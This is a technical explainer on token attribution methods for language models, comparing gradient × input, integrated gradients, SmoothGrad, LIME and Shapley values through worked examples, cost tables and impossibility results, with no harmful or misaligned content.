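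The zero vector has no special status in most models. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues point out that one-hot inputs always add up to one, so adding a constant to all the weights applied to a letter and subtracting it from the bias changes the scores but not the network's output. They recommend subtracting the mean weight first. Embeddings have a similar problem. If every embedding moves by the same vector *c* and the next layer subtracts *c*, the model's output and the gradient norms stay the same for every text, but gradient × input changes by $g_i \cdot c$.

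The larger problem is that $-e_i$ isn't a small change. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, write out what the approximation leaves out, which for the removal of one token is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e_i^\top H e_i$$

where *H* contains the second derivatives at some point between the embedding and zero. This term grows with the square of the step. The derivative can even be zero while a larger change in the same direction has a clear effect. Their own method combines second derivatives with attention between tokens and with the change in the prediction when each token is masked. Masking each token in turn is leave-one-out, so the method gives up the main advantage of gradients. On a test of whether scores fall on the sentence with the answer, they report 4.80 for HETA and −0.34 for integrated gradients with the model GPT-J. These figures are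 hard to interpret, because under the definition they give, a method with no negative scores can't exceed 1.

Gradient × input can also be much too large. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a ReLU with a threshold, $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 10.01$ the output is 0.01 and the slope is 1, so gradient × input is 10.01, about a thousand times the output. Just below 10 the score is 0. They saw this effect in a network trained to detect patterns in DNA, where gradient × input jumped at a certain strength of match and then differed little between good matches and better ones. On handwritten digits, however, gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients, which suggests that such failures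 weren't common there.

Li and colleagues found a case in ordinary text where gradients are misleading. Their simple recurrent network, which processes one word at a time, correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. The gradients were large only in the second half, which would suggest that "I hate the movie" had no effect on the result. But the model confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" as positive on its own, so the first half must have made the full sentence's result negative despite its low scores. For the shorter sentence "I hate the movie", the gradients did stand out at "hate".

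The sign of a score isn't always reliable either. For one sentence in the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, gradient × input gave scores with the opposite sign to the other methods. The tutorial recommends against relying much on gradient × input for the small classifier it examines.

Some training programs already use this score. *Photon* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about 3D medical scans and learns which image tokens to drop. During training, it takes each token's vector from partway through the model and computes its dot product with the derivative of the loss. The dot product determines whether the token becomes more or less likely to stay. The size of the adjustment comes from the sum of the absolute values of the products in each dimension, so positive and negative products don't cancel. In the first row of the table above, the dot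 product is 0.2 but this sum is 1.0.

If a token's dot product with the derivative of the loss is positive, then by the Taylor estimate, shrinking the token to zero should lower the loss, which is a reason to drop it. Fang and colleagues' update seems to make such tokens more likely to stay, although this depends on a function they describe only as monotonic. Their trained model still beat the two other fine-tuned models in their comparison, so if the sign is wrong, the results did not make it obvious.

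### Saturation

The most common reason for a score that is too small is saturation, where the output has levelled off and small changes no longer affect it. A classifier with two labels often turns a logit *z* into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big)$$

Suppose "tedious" contributes 6 to the logit for "negative" and the other words contribute nothing. The probability is $\sigma(6) = 0.9975$. Without "tedious" it would be $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the leave-one-out score is 0.4975. The slope at 6 is only $0.9975 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.0025$, however, and gradient × input is

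$$0.00247 \times 6 \approx 0.015$$

This is about 34 times too small, for a word that decided the answer by itself.

The sigmoid is the last step in the model, so it multiplies the gradient of every token in the text by the same 0.0025. This doesn't change the ranking within that text, so a program that masks the top 15% of tokens in each text will still pick the same ones. But a program that applies one threshold to all texts will pick hardly any tokens from texts on which the model is confident.

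Saturation inside the network can change the ranking itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its derivative is 0. Now add a second input with a small linear effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$$

At (2, 1), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.1. Gradient × input scores them 0 and 0.1, which ranks them in the wrong order. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, there is no simple way to tell whether a token with a gradient near zero is irrelevant or saturated. A program that drops low-scoring tokens would drop both kinds.

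### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the input, including the part where the output is still changing. If $x$ is the text's embeddings and $x'$ the baseline's, the score of token *i* is

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model reads the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ the real text, and at 0.5 a mixture in which every embedding is halfway. The integral averages the gradient over all these points. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero vector as the baseline for every token. (How the choice of baseline affects the scores is a subject in its own right.)

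The scores always add up to the change in output. To see why, write $h(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the way. By the chain rule,

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (e_i - e_i') \cdot \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial e_i}$$

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, and integrating the left side gives $h(1) - h(0)$. Therefore

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

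In the sigmoid example, the logit rises from 0 to 6 along the path. The average slope is $(0.9975 - 0.5)/6 = 0.083$, and multiplying by 6 gives "tedious" a score of 0.4975, the same as its leave-one-out score. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is also correct.

The two methods agree here only because a single token is responsible for the whole change. Suppose instead that "tedious" contributes 4 to the logit and "dull" contributes 2. Integrated gradients divide the same 0.4975 in that proportion, giving 0.33 and 0.17. But removing "tedious" alone lowers the probability by only 0.12, and removing "dull" alone by 0.016. Integrated gradients move all the tokens from the baseline to their actual values together, so a token's score is its share of the total change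 and doesn't predict the effect of removing that token alone.

A computer has to replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The formula in the 2017 paper takes the gradient at the end of each step. With one step and a zero baseline, this is just gradient × input. Taking it in the middle of each step works much better for the sigmoid:

| Steps | Gradient at the end of each step | Gradient in the middle |
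|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.349 | 0.498 |
| 20 | 0.460 | 0.498 |
| 50 | 0.483 | 0.498 |

A real network is less smooth than a sigmoid. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the right total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding steps if the two don't match. Gradient × input has no such check. Errors in different tokens can cancel, though, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that each score is correct.

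When applied to a model that classifies questions by the kind of answer needed, the method gave high scores to "how many" in questions that ask for a number, as one would hope. It also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Someone looking for misleading tokens in training data would want to find cases like this.

The theoretical argument for integrated gradients is similar to the one for Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) require that an input get a non-zero score if changing it alone changes the output, and that two networks that always give the same outputs get the same scores. Gradients fail the first requirement because of saturation. Integrated gradients meet both, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the straight line from baseline to input is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and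 Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new results, each with its own requirements and restricted to a certain class of methods. As with SHAP, such a proof is a reason to use the method only if one wants the properties it starts from.

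DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, gets around saturation with less computation. It replaces the slope of each unit in the network with the change in the unit's output from a reference, divided by the change in its input. This ratio can be non-zero where the slope is zero, and the method needs only one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs. Sarpong and Commey report that a common version of DeepLIFT comes close to integrated gradients in simple networks, but not in networks with attention, which nearly all current language models have.

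### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradients can also be erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivatives for one pixel while changing an image by an amount too small to see. The network's answer stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives fluctuated sharply. They concluded that the gradient at a single point is less meaningful than an average over nearby points, and proposed

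$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

where each $\varepsilon_k$ is random Gaussian noise. A noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best to them, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples.

Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that point. This doesn't hold if one takes absolute values before averaging, as in some descriptions of SmoothGrad.

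Squared SmoothGrad also drops the sign. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, square the gradient from each noisy copy of the input and then average. They note that this variant was unpublished, although it was the default in the open-source code for SmoothGrad. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same name for the square of the average. If two noisy copies give gradients of 1 and −1, Hooker and colleagues' version gives a score of 1 and the other gives 0. The two scores always differ by the variance of the gradients, so an input with an erratic gradient scores high on Hooker and colleagues' version but may score low on the other. Squaring first did far better than plain SmoothGrad in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests on images.

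It isn't clear how much of this applies to text. A slightly noisy photograph is still a photograph, but a noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any token, and a language model may never have processed anything like it. Smilkov and colleagues also judged their maps by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object in a sample of 200 images, which tests only plausibility. Using the method to choose tokens also requires setting a noise level, and there is no principled way to pick one.

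### Which output to differentiate

Every gradient score needs an output to differentiate, and this choice can change which token comes first. A classifier with several labels turns its logits $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Simonyan and colleagues used the logit rather than the probability when they generated images typical of a class. They reasoned that a program can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the logits of the others. But the competition between labels may be exactly what matters for explaining a prediction.

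Take the text "a rather tedious film" and a classifier with three labels whose logits are simple sums. Suppose "film" adds 2 to every logit. "Tedious" adds 1.5 to "negative" and 0.5 to "neutral" and takes 1 from "positive". "Rather" adds 0.5 to "negative" and "positive" and takes 1 from "neutral", and "a" has no effect. The probability of "negative" is then 0.86, and gradient × input gives these scores:

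| Output | film | tedious | rather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "negative" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "negative" | 0 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Loss, if "negative" is correct | 0 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Logit of "negative" minus "neutral" | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Logit of "negative" minus "positive" | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

"Film" ranks first for the logit, but it raises all three logits equally and so has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) correct for this by subtracting the average score over all classes. "Tedious" ranks first for the probability, and "rather" ranks first for explaining why the answer was "negative" and not "neutral".

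The rows for probability and loss have the same order for a general reason. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The gradient of the log-probability of class $c$ is the gradient of that class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Multiplying it by $p_c$ gives the gradient of the probability, and multiplying it by −1 gives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class $c$. All three therefore rank the tokens of one text identically, apart from the sign. The gradient of the logit alone lacks the second term, so it can rank them differently. With integrated gradients, even the probability and the loss can give different rankings, because $p_c$ changes along the path from the baseline to the input.

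For the difference between two answers, Yin and Neubig subtract the outputs first and then take the norm of the gradient:

$$\big\| \nabla_{e_i} \big( q(y_t) - q(y_f) \big) \big\|_1$$

where $y_t$ is the actual next token and $y_f$ the alternative. Subtracting two norms would give something else. A token that raises both answers strongly, but in different dimensions, has a large score here even if its two norms are equal. For gradient × input the order doesn't matter, because the dot product of a difference is the difference of the dot products. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out both contrastive scores for language models.

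The loss on the correct answer seems the natural choice for training, since training reduces it, but it has two side effects. First, as the model learns a text, $1 - p_c$ shrinks, and so do all the text's scores. If all texts share one threshold, selection would therefore shift towards texts the model still gets wrong, including mislabelled ones. Second, a next-token model's loss is a sum over all positions, so its gradient at a token measures the token's net effect on all later predictions. A word that improves one prediction and worsens another may therefore score close to zero.

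### Large gradients on mask tokens

*Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients with the effects of changing the text in masked diffusion language models. These models write by starting from a row of mask tokens and filling them in, and the paper tests whether extra masks interfere with reading the prompt. It studies LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, and Dream, whose training began from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary next-token model.

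The tasks were small puzzles with one-token answers, such as picking the adjective out of three words. Each prompt mixed 10 examples of the right task with 40 examples of another. Piskorz and colleagues added mask tokens after the question and recorded only the model's answer at the first one. They also added 50 masks and computed the L2 norm of the gradient of the answer's logit at every token, then normalised the results:

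| Model | Added masks | Last 50 ordinary tokens | All ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Base | 0.282 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| LLaDA-Base | 0.234 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.057 | 0.017 |

By this measure, the masks matter about 50 times as much as ordinary tokens in both base models, and slightly more in Dream than in LLaDA. But adding masks reduced accuracy much more in LLaDA, by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the version trained to follow instructions. The two Dream models lost 6 and 8 points with about 20 masks and were otherwise fairly robust. When the researchers added dots instead of masks, LLaDA lost only 3 and 10 points, so most of its loss came from the masks themselves. For Dream, dots and masks had similar effects.

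Someone who ranked tokens by gradient norm would have concluded that masks disrupt Dream at least as much as LLaDA. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that differences in training can produce behaviour that gradients don't fully reflect. Another possible reason is that the norm measures sensitivity to small changes in a mask's embedding, in the direction with the most effect, while the experiment added or removed whole masks. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy depends only on the chosen answer, which can stay the same even when a logit changes a lot.

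A second result from the same paper supports this conclusion. Both diffusion models became steadily less accurate as the useful examples moved further from the question. The gradients instead formed a U-shape, high for examples at the beginning of the prompt and for those near the question.

These findings are a particular concern for masked language modelling. If a program computes gradient norms on text that already contains masks, the masks may get by far the largest scores. The program would at least have to leave them out before normalising or ranking the other tokens' scores.

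### The cost in backward passes

A backward pass that only has to reach the embeddings costs about as much as a forward pass, because it can skip the derivatives for the parameters. Counting a full training step as three forward passes, as before, the costs for one text of 1,000 tokens and one output are roughly these:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
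| Gradient norm or gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 0 | 330 |
| LIME, original defaults | 5,000 | 0 | 1,700 |

Combining methods multiplies the number of passes. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps for integrated gradients and 15 noisy samples for SmoothGrad, so applying both takes 375 forward and 375 backward passes, which is about as much computation as 250 training steps.

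Gradient × input can take almost no extra computation during training, because the backward pass of an ordinary training step already computes the derivative of the loss at every embedding to update the embeddings. But by then the model has processed the text, so it is too late to mask or drop tokens in that step. The program has to either save the scores for the next time it uses the text, when the model will have changed, or run a separate pass before the training step.

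The advantage of gradients over leave-one-out also depends on needing scores for only one output. Scoring how much each of 1,000 tokens matters to each of 1,000 next-token predictions takes about 1,000 backward passes with gradients, one per prediction, or about 1,000 forward passes with leave-one-out, one per removed token. The two methods then need about the same compute, and leave-one-out measures the effect of removal directly.

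## Where the scores disagree: redundant and interacting tokens

Redundant tokens carry the same information, like "tedious" and "dull" in a bad review, and leave-one-out can give both a score of zero. Tokens can also interact so that neither has any effect without the other. A model with only two words is enough to show how differently the methods treat these cases.

### Two words that do the same job

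Suppose a classifier judges a review positive if it contains "great" or "liked". Let *a* be 1 if "great" is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *b* be the same for "liked". The output is

$$f(a, b) = a + b - ab$$

which is 1 if the review has either word or both. Take a review that has both.

Without "great", the review still has "liked", so the output stays at 1 and the leave-one-out score of "great" is 0. The gradient with respect to *a* is $1 - b$, which is also 0 because *b* is 1. The same is true of "liked", so both methods give zero to the only two words that the classifier uses. Dropping every word with a score of zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

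Shapley values avoid this. "Great" gets full credit if it comes before "liked" in the random order and no credit if it comes after, so its value is ½. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero raise *a* and *b* together from 0 to 1, which gives the same answer:

$$\int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A LIME-type fit usually gives something in between. Suppose that the fit multiplies the weight of a sample by *w* for each word dropped from it. The coefficient of "great" is then

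$$\frac{w}{1 + w}$$

or 0.09 for *w* = 0.1, 0.33 for *w* = 0.5 and 0.5 for *w* = 1. The reason comes from a result in game theory. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, study players who form coalitions, and words in a text fit the same mathematics. The coefficient in such a fit is the average effect of removing the word when each of the other words is present with probability $p = 1/(1+w)$. Removing "great" matters only if "liked" is missing, which has probability $1 - p = w/(1+w)$.

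Marichal and Mathonet also show that the Shapley value is the average of these coefficients over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out is the case *p* = 1, where no other word is missing. So all three methods measure the effect of removing "great", and their scores differ only because they remove different amounts of the text around it.

### Two words that count only together

Now suppose the output is 1 only if the review contains both "not" and "bad", as in "not bad at all". If *a* and *b* stand for these two words, the function is $f = ab$, the toy model that Sarpong and Commey use for integrated gradients.

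Removing either word drops the output from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1, and the two scores sum to twice the output. The gradient with respect to *a* is *b*, which is also 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients again give each word ½, and the LIME-type fit gives each $1/(1+w)$.

The choice of method can therefore change the ranking within one text. Imagine a review of ten different words that includes all four of these, and a model whose output is the sum of the two rules. Leave-one-out puts "not" and "bad" first and gives "great" and "liked" nothing, while Shapley values put all four level. For LIME, the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau give these scores, which depend on the kernel width:

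| Kernel width | "great", "liked" | "not", "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 25 (default) | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LIME's scores are close to leave-one-out scores when its kernel is narrow and match Shapley values when the kernel is wide. The kernel width, which is an arbitrary setting, therefore determines how much LIME lowers a word's score for being redundant.

### Equal scores, different effects

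Consider a third model, which gives half a point for each word:

$$f(a, b) = \frac{a + b}{2}$$

Here the two words neither overlap nor depend on each other, and every method gives each of them ½. These are the scores of one word under the three models:

| Method | Either word is enough | Half a point each | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | ½ | 1 |
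| LIME-type fit, *w* = 0.5 | 0.33 | ½ | 0.67 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The last two rows are the same for all three models. If you know only that a word's Shapley value is ½, you can't tell whether dropping it will leave the output unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero.

The range of possible effects is even wider than this. Take the family of models

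$$f_t(a, b) = t\,ab + (1 - t)\,\frac{a + b}{2}$$

where $t = -1$ gives the "or" model, 0 the average and 1 the "and" model. Both words have a Shapley value of ½ whatever *t* is, but removing one of them lowers the output by $(1+t)/2$. If the output is a logit, *t* can be any number. At $t = -3$, removing "great" raises the output from 1 to 2, even though its score is positive.

Leave-one-out gets each single removal right, by definition, but it can't predict what happens when both words go. Two scores of zero might belong to two redundant words or to two irrelevant ones. To find out, one has to run the model with both words missing and compute

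$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0) + f(0,0)$$

which is −1 for the "or" model, 0 for the average and 1 for the "and" model. Marichal and Mathonet trace this measure of interaction back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. They also give an example in which the interaction between two players depends on a third. In terms of words, suppose a review counts as positive if it has at least two of "great", "liked" and "superb". If "superb" is present, either of the other words is enough, so they are redundant. Without "superb", the model needs both. Whether two words are redundant is therefore a fact about the whole text, and a list of synonyms won't settle it.

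LIME's $R^2$ drops when words interact, but the drop doesn't show whether the words are redundant or only have an effect together. When all four combinations of keeping or removing two words are weighted equally, $R^2$ is 1 for the average model and ⅔ for each of the others.

Shapley values also shrink as redundancy increases. If any one of five words is enough for an output of 1, each gets a value of 0.2. A sixth word that independently adds 0.3 then ranks above them all. Dropping the five lowest-scoring words removes the whole group and lowers the output by 1, while dropping the sixth word and four of the group would lower it by only 0.3.

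Gradient methods have another weakness. Because they treat words as partly present, two models can give the same output for every possible text and still get different gradient scores. The function $a + b - ab^2$ has the same output as the "or" model for all four combinations of words, but at (1, 1) its gradient × input is 0 for "great" and −1 for "liked", and its integrated gradients are ⅔ and ⅓. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values are the same for both models, because they only use texts in which each word is either present or absent.

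Redundancy also occurs in trained networks. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers and then removed parts of them. Some parts ranked much higher by gradient than by the damage from removing them. Removing one of these parts lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times more damage, but that compares the joint loss with the average loss from one part, and the ratio to the sum of the individual losses would be smaller. The experiment isn't direct evidence about tokens, because it removed parts of a model and used gradients with respect to the model's parameters. But these redundant parts had large gradients, which suggests that redundancy doesn't always push gradient scores towards zero as it does in the "or" model.

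### The impossibility theorem

Shapley values and integrated gradients fail in these examples because different models can have the same scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this type. Their question is what a feature's score reveals about how the output responds when that feature moves a little, up to a distance δ from its current value. The theorem has four premises:

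1. The method is complete, which means that the scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the baseline. (The baseline can be one reference input or a whole distribution of them.)
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model.
3. The class of possible models is rich. It has to include models that behave in whichever way is under test near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.
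4. The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood, more than δ away from the feature's current value.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two premises (with some smoothness conditions for integrated gradients). Now take any two ways in which the output might respond near the input, such as rising and staying flat, and suppose that someone has to decide between them from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of a right answer when the first response is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability of a right answer when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem's conclusion is

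$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Flipping a coin gives ½ + ½ and always giving the first answer gives 1 + 0, so no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof is short. Consider a model that uses only one feature, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0. By completeness, the score is $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are three functions that all pass through 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

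- a straight line, which is rising at the input;
- a line that reaches 1 at 0.8 and then stays flat;
- a line that climbs to 1.2 at 0.8 and then falls, with a slope of −1.

All three functions get a score of 1, but within 0.2 of the input one rises, one is flat and one falls. The general proof similarly fixes any desired behaviour near the input, then adjusts the function's slope further away to give any desired score. The fourth premise is necessary because changes further away affect the score only if the baseline is also in that region. Linearity then extends the argument to models with many features.

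This produces two models with different behaviour and the same score. Any rule for reading the scores gives the first answer with the same probability *q* for both models, so it is right with probability *q* for one and $1 - q$ for the other, and these add up to 1.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still may not. But dropping a word is a large change, so this result doesn't help someone who wants to do that.

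The theorem concerns the worst models, but they also have a result about typical ones. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. In the proof, they assume without stating it that the baseline has an average of zero, and the result can fail otherwise. For example, if *n* is 2 and the baseline is always close to 0.9, the signs almost always agree.

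### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as wine measurements and credit applications, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. The two tasks were to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the model on 20 such copies of the example.

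SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing. For integrated gradients, a baseline that set every feature to its minimum generally worked better than an all-zero baseline, but there was no way to know this in advance.

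These results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived functions, but the experiments differ from choosing tokens in several ways. None of the datasets was text, and the researchers left out categorical features, which are the most similar to words. Moving one pixel by a tenth of its range is also very different from removing a word. Their version of LIME added random noise to features instead of deleting them, so its better results don't carry over to LIME for text.

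### How far the theorem reaches

The proof requires the feature to have values between the baseline and the input, and near the input, where the function can vary freely. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few values. A position in a text can hold any token in the vocabulary, so the theorem may well apply to replacing one word with another.

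A token, however, is either present or absent. If a model adds up a separate effect for each token, the score of token *i* is $f_i(1) - f_i(0)$, which is exactly the effect of removing it. In this case, the two properties behind the impossibility theorem make the score correct.

The problem returns when tokens interact. In the family $f_t$ above, Shapley values and integrated gradients are ½ for every *t*, while the effect of removing a word can take any value. Using these scores to tell the "or" model from the "and" model is therefore no better than guessing, for the same reason as in the proof. This version of the result also requires that the class of models include both functions and that the method treat interchangeable words equally. The second requirement is needed because completeness and linearity alone don't determine how to divide the credit between two interacting words. A developer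 could trust the scores much more if the model were known to have hardly any interactions, but it would be odd to assume this about a language model.

The theorem shows that a method can satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP does, and still produce scores that aren't a reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise it, not quite accurately, as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

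Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a broader negative conclusion that also covers gradients. They call an explanation informative if knowing it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well the set can fit random labels. Gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores are not informative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the possible functions have small enough slopes and curvature, and SHAP scores do if the possible trees are shallow enough.

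This definition is stricter than someone who only wants to drop a word needs. By the same argument, knowing the model's exact output for one more input would also be uninformative, because a sufficiently flexible function can pass through that point and take any value elsewhere. Yet if that input is the text with one token removed, its output is enough to show the effect of removing that token. The result is a good reason not to generalise from one text's scores to other texts, but a weaker reason to distrust a direct measurement.

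*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) offers a positive result for people who average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with low averages, but it first shows that this can go wrong. Its example is a function on data arranged in a ring, where one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every data point although the output clearly depends on it. SHAP combines feature values from different examples, so it also runs the model on points outside the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the real effect.

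Their solution is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling could produce, the output doesn't depend on that feature, so it is safe to discard. A small average gives a similar but weaker guarantee. With text, shuffling each position separately would produce strings of unrelated words. The guarantee also applies to removing a feature from every input, not to dropping one token from one text.

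Redundancy also causes a problem when one model's scores guide the training of another. If "great" and "liked" nearly always appear together in the training data, one model may rely on "great" and an equally accurate model on "liked". A faithful ranking has to put the word each model relies on first, so it can't be stable across the two. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with verification in the proof checker Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Averaging scores over many models makes them stable again, but it gives correlated features equal scores, so the ranking no longer orders them.

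### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. Suppose the task is to find out whether the output ever rises by at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ, and that the output never changes faster than *L* times the change in the input. They propose drawing *n* random values of the feature within that range and running the model on each. If the output rises at all, the feature matters. This never raises a false alarm, and they calculate the probability of detecting a real effect as

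$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

Testing a group of features that may act together takes many more runs, because with *k* features the fraction becomes $(2\varepsilon/L\delta)^k$. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, each of ten features can change by 5%, *L* is 1, and the test must detect a 1% change in the output. The fraction is then $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, and a 90% chance of detection takes around 20,000 runs. With 20 features, it takes about 200 million. These figures are too low for the worst case, because the formula assumes that the sensitive region lies fully inside the range. If the region is in a corner, the fraction for ten features is $0.2^{10}$, and detection takes over 20 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing the inputs can avoid exponential growth in the number of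 runs for every model.

For a single token, the recommendation amounts to leave-one-out. A token is either present or absent, so one extra run of the model is enough to measure the effect of removing it, without random sampling or an assumption about *L*. One run is also enough for a set of tokens already chosen, regardless of its size or how its tokens interact.

Searching for the right set of tokens takes many model runs. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, so checking every pair for redundancy takes about 500 times as many runs as leave-one-out. That check would still miss cases where any one of three words is enough to support the prediction, because removing two of them changes nothing. Checking larger sets takes far more runs, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten tokens from the same text.

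## How scores change with sampling, replacement values and baselines

LIME's scores vary between runs because it draws its samples at random. Integrated gradients avoid this, but they need a baseline. Every method that hides tokens also needs a replacement value. The user chooses the number of samples, the baseline and the replacement value, often by accepting a default.

Random sampling adds noise, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. The replacement value and the baseline are conventions that determine what the score measures, so adding samples only gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity.

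### Repeating LIME on the same input

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on the same model and the same case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 samples and picked five features, but only three features appeared in every run.

They also tested a network that predicts sepsis from hospital records, with 25 measurements at 24 points in time, or 600 features. They compared lists of top features using the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five have an index of 0.67 if they share four features and 0.11 if they share one. The average index between runs was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two runs typically agreed on only one or two of the top five features. A long document can easily have as many distinct words as this model had features.

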